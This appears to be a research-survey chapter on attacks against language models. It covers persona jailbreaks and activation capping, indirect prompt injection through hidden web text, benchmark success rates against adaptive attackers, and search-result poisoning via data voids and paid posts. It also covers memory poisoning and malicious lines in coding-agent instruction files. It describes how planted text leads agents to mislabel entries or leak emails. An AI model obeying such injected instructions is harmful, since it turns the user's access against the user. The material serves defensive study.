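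Drift could still be harmful for two reasons. First, as Lu and colleagues point out, a user's latest message partly reflects the conversation before it. Second, a person in distress is unlikely to switch to asking for help with a spreadsheet, so the conversation may keep the model away from the Assistant persona for as long as the user needs it to behave well.

Models also differ in how they drift. Danilov and colleagues identified a state of immersion that is normal in role-play and stories but sometimes appeared in the default setting when users expressed strong emotion. Gemma entered it at once, while Llama 3.1 8B did so gradually over several turns. A monitor designed to detect sudden changes could miss gradual drift.

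### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant would alter every answer, including the good ones. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when a model has moved too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The position of h along the axis is ⟨h, v⟩, computed by multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding the results.

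Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, −0.5) and τ = 1.2:

⟨h, v⟩ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2

min(0.2 − 1.2, 0) = −1

h ← (1, −0.5) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.3)

The new position is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is the minimum. The part of h at right angles to the axis stays the same, so the model should keep most of what it has computed about the subject. If the position had started at 1.5, the second line would have given 0 and h would not have changed.

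The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded across all the roles and the default Assistant, a value close to the Assistant's average. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reported no capping results for Gemma.

Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and suggested that isolated users seek out other people.

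A 60% cut is a large improvement, but from a starting rate between 65.3% and 88.5% it would still leave a rate between about 26% and 35%, far above the rate for the same questions without a jailbreak. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ using these same jailbreaks and ability tests, so the results may be somewhat better than capping would achieve on new ones. None of the jailbreaks was designed to defeat capping. An attacker who knew about the cap could look for a harmful character that stays close to the Assistant end, and a cap along a single direction cannot rule that out. Lu and colleagues doubt that one straight line captures everything about the Assistant.

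None of the three models tested was at the frontier when the work appeared, and none was trained to reason at length. The users in the long conversations were simulated. Capping also requires access to a model's activations while it runs, unlike safeguards that only check text or restrict tools. A company can apply it to its own closed model, but customers who use that model over the internet cannot add it themselves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add capping, or leave it out if they want the harmful personas.

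## Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Persona instructions are one of many kinds of text that attackers can use to misdirect a running model. All of these attacks depend on how the model receives its input.

### One sequence of tokens

Let s be the system prompt, u the user's message and d a web page that the software has fetched. The software joins them end to end into a single sequence of tokens, and the model computes

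p_θ(y | s, u, d)

with the same weights θ for every token, whoever wrote it.

The software inserts marker tokens that show where each part of the input begins and who supplied it. These markers affect the answer only because developers trained the model on many examples in which text after one marker deserved more weight than text after another. The ranking that puts the operator above the user, and the user above a web page, is therefore a learned tendency stored in the model's parameters, θ. It usually holds in situations that resemble the training examples and may fail in others. An operating system, by contrast, checks a person's permissions before it opens a file, and the wording of the request cannot change the result.

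A model trained to ignore every instruction in a retrieved document would fail at a lot of ordinary work. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the steps in the manual. The model therefore has to distinguish the instructions the user would want it to carry out from the others, and an attacker can write text that causes it to make the wrong choice.

### Two kinds of attacker

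In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes messages designed to get something the developer trained the model to refuse. Besides personas, common techniques include giving a false reason for the request, disguising its wording, spreading it over several messages, and having a program search for text that works. Persistence also helps. VentureBeat cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns.

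In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker leaves instructions in content the model will read while doing a task for the user, and never interacts with the model directly.

A jailbreaker sees every reply and can adjust the next message, but the company running the model can see the same conversation and close the account. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn which agents read it, what their users had asked for, or whether the attack worked. But the text can stay there without further effort and reach any number of agents. The harm usually differs too, because an injection has to make an agent take some action before the attacker gains much, while a jailbreak gives the attacker an answer directly.

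Pasted text falls between jailbreaks and injected instructions. If a user copies a suspicious email into a message and asks for a summary, the attacker's words appear after the marker for the user, even though the user has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages among the things developers need to handle differently with that model.

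### From web page to action

Suppose Maya asks an agent to find out when a botanical garden opens on Saturday and to put a visit in her calendar. A prankster has added an instruction to the garden's web page, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to call any such visit "Penguin Day".

1. The software places the system prompt and Maya's request in the context. The model writes a request to fetch the garden's page.
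2. The software fetches the page, strips it down to plain text and adds the text to the context. The colour of the letters disappears in the process, so the prankster's line looks the same as the opening hours.
3. The model writes a request to create a calendar entry. If the extra line has made "Penguin Day" the most probable title, that is probably the title it writes.
4. The software checks that the request has the right format and that the agent may use the calendar. Both are true, so it creates the entry.

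Only the third step went wrong. The prankster had no access to Maya's calendar, but the agent did, and it used that access on the prankster's behalf. If the agent could also read Maya's email and send messages, an attacker could have used the same steps to make it forward her private emails.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he accepts that the two look alike, because in both an attacker supplies what should be data and the system acts on it as an instruction. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

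He objects because SQL injection has a fix. Suppose a library website has a box for an author's name. If the program pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a database command, a visitor who types more than a name can change what the command does. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command first, with a blank in it, and the name separately. The command is already fixed when the name is filled in, so the database can only treat the name as something to look up, whatever it contains.

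Language models have no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in a parameterised SQL query. David C writes that a model only predicts the next token, and that developers who train it to favour some text, or who mark other text as data, are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. A security engineer who thinks of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection may therefore expect a complete fix and build a product that depends on one.

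He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into misusing them. Maya's agent was one. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit what the model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

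The comparison describes the cause accurately but is misleading about the remedy. His argument is not a proof, and he says only that injection may never be fully preventable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December. Neither statement rules out a model that follows injected instructions very rarely, and researchers can measure how rarely a model does so.

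### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The simplest way to measure a model's robustness is to test it on attacks that worked against earlier models. Such a fixed test is easy to run and gives every model the same attacks. But a model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, and once most models score near the maximum, the test no longer shows which are more robust. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 dropped an older benchmark for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

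In an adaptive test, the attacker learns from each result and tries again. The attacker can be a person or another model, such as GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its other models. Adaptive tests are closer to what a determined adversary would do, but their results depend on the attacker's skill as well as the model's resistance, so a weak attacker's low success rate is little evidence that the model is resistant.

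The number of attempts matters as much as the kind of attack. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For small p, this is close to k × p at first and then levels off towards 1. Even a rate that seems negligible for one attempt may matter if an attacker can make hundreds.

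### The Gray Swan results

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built a benchmark for indirect prompt injection with several model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company held a competition in which people attacked frontier models in 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools, and control of a computer through its screen. Attackers tried to make the models take irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. After duplicates were removed, the benchmark contained 1,130 attacks that worked well across the models in the competition.

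Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 5.5%. The 15-attempt rates for two other Claude models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, were 2.6% and 5.9%. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rate was 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% for the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

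The gap between Claude and the other models is large, but the comparison is imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, and this would tend to understate Claude's advantage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been one of the targets in the competition, so some of the attacks suited it particularly well, and Anthropic doesn't treat its result as comparable. Anthropic also chose which results to publish about its own product. Because the organisers kept the attacks that transferred best, the rates are for strong attacks that people wrote for other models. A typical line of hidden text on a web page would probably succeed less often, though an attack written specifically for Opus 5 might succeed more often.

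### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times as dangerous

The formula gives higher figures than Gray Swan measured. For Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the arithmetic is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 0.030, or 3.0%

1 − (1 − 0.005)^15 ≈ 0.072, or 7.2%

The table compares measured and calculated rates for these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 results, which are from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

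| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Rounding explains some of the difference for Opus 5, since 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. But even 0.15% would give 2.2%, slightly more than the measured 2.0%. For Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, the difference is far too big for rounding to explain.

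The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks on a model never succeeded in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeeded 5.6% of the time in the last one. The average success rate for one attempt would be 5.6% ÷ 28 = 0.2%, the same as Opus 5's. Fifteen attempts would succeed at least once in the weak scenario 58% of the time and never in the others, so the average would be 58% ÷ 28, or about 2.1%. The extra attempts add nothing in the 27 safe scenarios, and repeated successes in the weak one count only once. The same thing happened with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which worked mostly on a minority of prompts.

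More generally, if p_i is the chance of success in scenario i and p̄ is the average of these chances, then

average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

and the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally vulnerable (or k is 1). Attempts can also resemble each other. If an attacker tries ten versions of one idea and the first fails, the other nine are more likely to fail too.

This is only partly reassuring. An average of 2.0% within 15 attempts could mean that every use of a model carries a small risk, or that most uses are safe and a few are quite dangerous. An attacker who finds a dangerous use will keep returning to it, so the average over 28 scenarios may be a poor guide for a company with a single product.

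### A stronger attacker

The July system card for Opus 5 also reported tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns which attacks work. Gray Swan trained it against earlier models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 (using extended reasoning), compared with 7.03% on Opus 4.8. Over 200 attempts per scenario, it still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 13 of the 40.

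Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a repeat of the coding test with two versions of Shade. The earlier version now succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5. The new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest rate at 19.47%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

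Part of this comes from how Anthropic now runs its models. When a classifier flags a request as related to hacking, the older Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack recorded against Fable 5.1 was actually against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is an impressive result, although the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks before they reached Fable 5.1. By contrast, some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

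Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test more demanding than real conditions. Gray Swan had optimised it on the scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. For these reasons, 90.93% is a poor estimate of the danger to an ordinary user. But the result for the same model in the same scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because of the attacker's training.

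The Decoder had suggested in July that Opus 5 might have solved injection for agents that use a web browser, because no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios Anthropic tested with extra safeguards switched on. Without those safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. Professional testers had prepared the attacks behind both figures. The September coding result concerns a different task, but it is a reason not to assume that the problem is permanently solved.

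### The newest models

The September system card also has the most recent Gray Swan benchmark figures, and Fable 5.1 did best. Attacks on it succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

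Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, and the model had not become worse since then. The benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic could include more of the attacks because it had stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in recent competitions. The tests also included the switch to older models. Rates from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly, and progress is better tracked by comparing models within the same version.

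For Fable 5.1, the formula happens to fit. Anthropic's raw counts come to five successes in 7,124 trials, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives the reported 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rounded rate of 0.1% would give 1.5%. With so few successes, one or two more would have changed the result noticeably. The remaining weakness was mostly in operating a computer through its screen, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for other tools.

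Later releases seem to have continued the trend. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5, or came close, on every injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) described a similar improvement in the small, cheap Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. The September benchmark came too early to include that model or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Fable 5.1 figures are the autumn's best on this test rather than the limit of what the newest models can do.

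### Attacks in real use

The most consequential public case of 2026 involved Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June with classifiers meant to prevent misuse of its hacking capabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have bypassed these restrictions with prompts alone, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Outsiders find such disputes hard to settle because publishing the full evidence could help others repeat the attack.

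According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls within weeks, and the model returned around July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but would also be easier to notice.

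There is less evidence about indirect injection. David C wrote in late 2025 that people regularly report such attacks in systems that use generative AI, and that OWASP, a non-profit group, ranks prompt injection as the top security risk for applications built on language models. But reports are a poor guide to how often the attacks occur or succeed. Maya would notice an entry called "Penguin Day", but if the agent forwarded an email, it might leave no trace that she would ever look at, and to an outside observer the action would look like something she had asked for. Researchers also publish the attacks they demonstrate, while criminals have good reason to keep quiet about theirs.

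Benchmarks estimate how likely an attack is to work once a model has read it, but the danger to users also depends on how many people plant such text and how many agents come across it. Anthropic illustrates the effect of the number of agents with an email containing a hidden instruction, which an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of following the instruction, one in the thousand would do so on average, compared with 500 if the chance were 50%.

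### Rewriting an attack and planting one

A backdoor and an injected instruction can make an agent take the same action, but they suit different attackers. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to choose the trigger and the behaviour before training ends. After that, they usually can't correct a mistake or respond to a new defence, and they may not know whether later training has weakened the backdoor. An attacker who injects instructions through a web page they control needs no influence over the model's training, and can rewrite the instructions every hour and keep whatever works.

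An attack text can also work on models newer than the one it was written for. In the September system card's browser tests, testers had first developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. The attacks still succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1, although older models had answered in 21 of the 29 successful cases. A backdoor, by contrast, exists only in the copies of the weights that contain it and in models built from them.

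Injected instructions are easier to detect than backdoors but harder to stop permanently. An injected instruction has to express what the attacker wants in some form, so a filter can search for it and an investigator can read it afterwards. But blocking known phrases achieves little because, as David C rightly says, an attacker can always reword them. A backdoor's trigger is much harder to recognise because it can be an ordinary phrase that contains no instruction. Once defenders find the backdoor, though, they can remove it by replacing the model with a clean copy, and the attacker can't restore it by rewording a prompt.

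An attacker can combine training-time and inference-time attacks. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was as permanent as any other change to θ, but it fetched a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program later, which gave the backdoor much of the flexibility of instructions on a web page.

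## Retrieved documents, search results and stored memory

Web pages, company documents, notes about the user and files of standing instructions outlast a single conversation, so text that an attacker inserts into them can reach many later contexts.

### From a question to an answer with sources

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The product is an invented example from Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. The model has learned nothing about it, so the software searches the web. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe the usual steps:

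1. The system rewrites the question as one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns candidate pages from its index, the stored record of pages it has collected.
3. A ranking program scores the candidates for relevance and credibility and keeps a few.
4. The software puts text from those pages into the context, and the model writes an answer from it with links to the sources.

A company's assistant searches its own documents in much the same way. The software often turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, that represent their meaning, and picks the passages with the highest similarity:

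similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

This score depends on subject matter, not truth, so "Ulvexa is safe for children" and "Ulvexa is dangerous for children" may both score highly.

An attacker can influence the first three steps. Praising Ulvexa in a forum for parents leads people to search for that name. Publishing pages about it gives the search engine something to find, and putting them on the right website helps them rank higher. The fourth step then happens automatically. To poison a company's private store, the attacker needs permission to edit a document or has to send one that the company files without checking.

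The choice of website matters because AI search services rely heavily on a few sources. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten services and found that each service's 20 most-cited domains supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. Many of those domains let the public post. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms linked to frequently cited domains, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. In a later test, no service cited the researchers' self-hosted blog within a week, even after 40 posts.

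### False claims and hidden instructions

A planted page can contain hidden instructions that the model follows or a false claim that it repeats, such as the claim that Ulvexa is safe. The model does nothing unusual when it repeats the claim, because the user wanted an answer based on web pages.

A filter for injected instructions can look for text addressed to an AI or commands unrelated to the user's request, but it will not catch a plausible lie, which has the same form as a true statement. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions over a web page's doesn't help, because a model can accept a page's false claim without disobeying the user. The system needs other evidence about Ulvexa, or a reason to distrust the source, to reject the claim. Low attack success rates on injection benchmarks such as Gray Swan's are therefore little evidence that a model resists false claims.

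### Subjects with few good sources

A data void is a subject with little or no reliable coverage. Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids in five topic areas and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in sceptical, neutral and excited tones.

The planted page's content or link appeared in 31% of responses. The rate was 42.3% for pages on established domains or on new domains that the researchers had submitted to search engines by hand, so pages that search engines had to find unaided did much worse. Sceptical wording reduced the success rate only slightly. The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited, so about 22% of all responses passed it on without a warning. These rates apply to people who search for the attacker's chosen term. The study did not test broader questions, such as which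 supplements are safe for children.

Liu and colleagues compared an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed online. They published one article on each topic on nine platforms and questioned the ten services for a week. Each article contained distinctive details that would show whether an answer had drawn on it.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article, after the first citation | Answers containing a planted detail, after the first citation |
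|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages exclude services that never cited an article and, for the other services, the days before their first citation. Across all ten services over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a planted detail.

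The opinion did worst, as one would expect if existing coverage crowds out a new page. But the invented product had no earlier coverage, and its details still rarely reached the answers. Perhaps questions about what to buy also bring up pages about real competing products. With only one topic of each kind, the experiment can't show whether this is the reason. It does show that citation is a poor measure of influence. After Perplexity first cited an article on the invented concept, it cited one in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated a planted detail.

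People already sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one AI search service cited the material within an hour. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit group for "biohackers" to influence AI answers. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* an FBI case in which an Oregon man allegedly used Google's AI summaries to pass as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

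### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to publish at scale is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They seem to have few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

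In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots it had asked about 15 false stories spread by the network repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes this to the articles entering the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard, quoted in Meduza (2025), wrote of "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, which is a different layer. The chatbots' answers alone do not show whether the claims came from training data or retrieved data.

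*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation, that chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked websites when better sources are missing, and that these references are not a sign of successful manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

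Differences in method could explain some of the gap between a third and 5%. NewsGuard started from specific false stories that the network was known to have spread, and reputable outlets may never have mentioned some of them. The two audits also used different prompts and different sets of chatbots. Both were small and tested models that companies have since replaced.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. A shortage of good sources explains why a model relied on a bad page, but someone still had to publish that page, and Guerra and colleagues showed that an attacker can do so deliberately. Publishing millions of articles makes it more likely that at least one will match an obscure question. Alyukov and colleagues seem to be right, however, that the volume of propaganda matters little on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. Neither audit shows that the network changed any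 model's weights.

### The false report of Donald Trump's death

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed false AI-written claims that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and that Vice President JD Vance had bitten him and also died. The claims came from Search Assist, a feature that writes short summaries for search queries.

The false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies began as a running joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning. A website called WKNA49 then published it as news. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited that article together with an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel, while Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies*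 (2026) calls it a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI. The article claimed that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had recommended the bite as a source of superpowers, which supports Jezebel's description.

The wording of the search helped. A published screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes he did. Trump is among the most heavily covered people, but hardly any reliable page discusses whether he died of rabies, so the query fell in a data void.

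### Telling a retrieval error from a learned one

The model draws its answer y from p_θ(y | x, d), where x is the question, d is the retrieved text and θ is the model's weights. An investigator can find the origin of an error by changing first d and then θ, keeping the other fixed each time.

| Test | If the claim came from retrieval | If the claim came from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model with search off | The error disappears | The error remains |
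| Leave search on but remove the source | The error disappears, unless other pages repeat it | The error remains |
| Give the same documents to a model trained before anyone published the claim | The error usually remains | The error disappears, unless the documents contain it too |

Answers vary, so each test needs many repetitions. If an error appears in 20% of answers with search on, ten correct answers in a row with search off are only weak evidence that search caused the error, because this would happen by chance about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) even if turning search off had no effect. For twenty correct answers in a row, the probability falls to about 1%.

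A third possibility is that the model made the claim up. A loaded question can produce a false answer even when the claim is in neither the model's context nor its training data. To check for this, the investigator should ask similar questions about other invented deaths. If the model also gives dates for those, the planted story may have had little to do with the error.

Outsiders often can't run these tests, because they can't turn off a product's search or see what it retrieved. In DuckDuckGo's case, the published evidence (the citations, the dates and the company's own account) all points to retrieval. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist generates answers from the web sources it cites. The supposed death was on June 7 and the press reported the answer on June 25, which left almost no time to train a model on the story and release it.

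The models' release dates also suggest that the false claim did not come from the weights. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists five models that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use. At least three (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b) came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed, so they cannot have learned the joke from it. It is not publicly known which model wrote the answer.

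DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it fixed the result. A quick fix fits a retrieval error, since a company can drop a source far faster than it can retrain a model, but blocking that one answer would look the same from outside. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data". That wording leaves open whether the claim came from training or retrieval, but on the evidence it almost certainly came from retrieval.

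A model's training data cannot include a death from last week, so the model has to rely on retrieved text for such questions. The weights still contributed, because they determine how the model uses that text. A better model might have detected that the article was absurd, or that the ABC story was about a man in Ohio and did not mention Trump.

A case from August came closer to a controlled test. Google Search gave a date of death for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was alive. In *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, McNeal (2026) traces the error to a vandalised Wikipedia page and reports that the date was gone from the results once the page was fixed. The information card that showed the date may not have involved a language model, but the same reasoning applies.

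Removing a source does not always work immediately. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that search indexes lag behind the web, so an index may keep supplying the old version of a page after its owner has corrected it.

### Notes that return in later sessions

Anyone who asks a similar question may get the same planted web page. A poisoned memory usually affects only one user, but it can return in that user's later sessions on its own. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes memory with two operations, which in simplified notation are:

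M_t = write(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = read(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request in session t, and τ_t is the full record of that session, including tool results. M_t is the set of notes saved afterwards, and c_t is the selection of earlier notes that the software puts into the context.

Suppose an agent reads a planted sentence in session 5. The sentence becomes part of τ₅, and the software may save a version of it in M₅. That version can return in session 6 or session 60, even after the original page has gone, and influence what the agent does and therefore what it saves next. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker changes a tool's result but not the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool results.

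The AgentPoison attack (2024) showed that a poisoned entry in an agent's long-term memory could take over the agent's actions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that attacks from this period were impractical because the attacker needed direct access to the memory store or the agent, which would have required the user's credentials. The main change in the 2026 research is that the attacker only has to get the assistant to read something.

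Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory about the user. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. A harmless memory of this kind might record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, and a dangerous one that the user wants exported files sent to a certain address. For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it:

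P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

The first probability varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions, so the attack could have succeeded in at most 7.5% of those cases, whatever happened in the later stages.

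The researchers measured the later stages in new conversations that did not include the original document. When a separate program managed the memory, they reported whole-chain success rates of 41.0% to 73.9% for conversational behaviour and up to 66% for agent tasks related to the false memory. The abstract gives 60–89% as the rate at which retrieved memories led to the attacker's intended action, but the introduction gives the same range for how often agents retrieved them, so the whole-chain figures are safer to rely on.

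*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. One likely reason is that saving a note is a normal, harmless-looking action, so a monitor has little reason to flag it. When the agent later retrieves the note, it may look like something the user said, with no sign that it came from a stranger's web page. The model then gives it more weight than it would have given the page.

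### Instruction files

Many coding agents load a file of standing instructions from the project folder at the start of each session. Developers use these files to tell the agent which tests to run or how to format code. The file works like a system prompt, but anyone who can edit the project can edit it.

A memory has to be saved and then retrieved before it can do harm. An instruction file skips both steps because the software loads the whole file every time, so the first two probabilities in the formula above are effectively 1 and the result depends only on the third. Developers also share these files along with their code, so a malicious line can reach everyone who works on the project or copies it. An agent with permission to edit files could add the line itself after reading an injected instruction elsewhere.

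A filter that looks for instructions is useless on an instruction file, which contains little else. The model also has good reason to follow those instructions, because the developer put the file there for that purpose. But instruction files are short and written in plain language, and most software projects record who changed each line, so a malicious line is easy to find if someone looks. People may not look when they download a stranger's project and start an agent in it.

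### How run-time text becomes training data

Text that an attacker plants for a running model can later affect the weights of another model through saved conversations. Some companies train new models on their users' chats, often unless the user opts out, while DuckDuckGo promises that its AI features do not train on users' data. A saved chat may include the user's messages, the retrieved pages and the model's answer. If the answer contains a false claim and the developer trains on it, the next model learns to produce that claim as an assistant's reply. Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated a version of this with agents, in which instructions planted in web pages ended up in the recordings used to train a student model.

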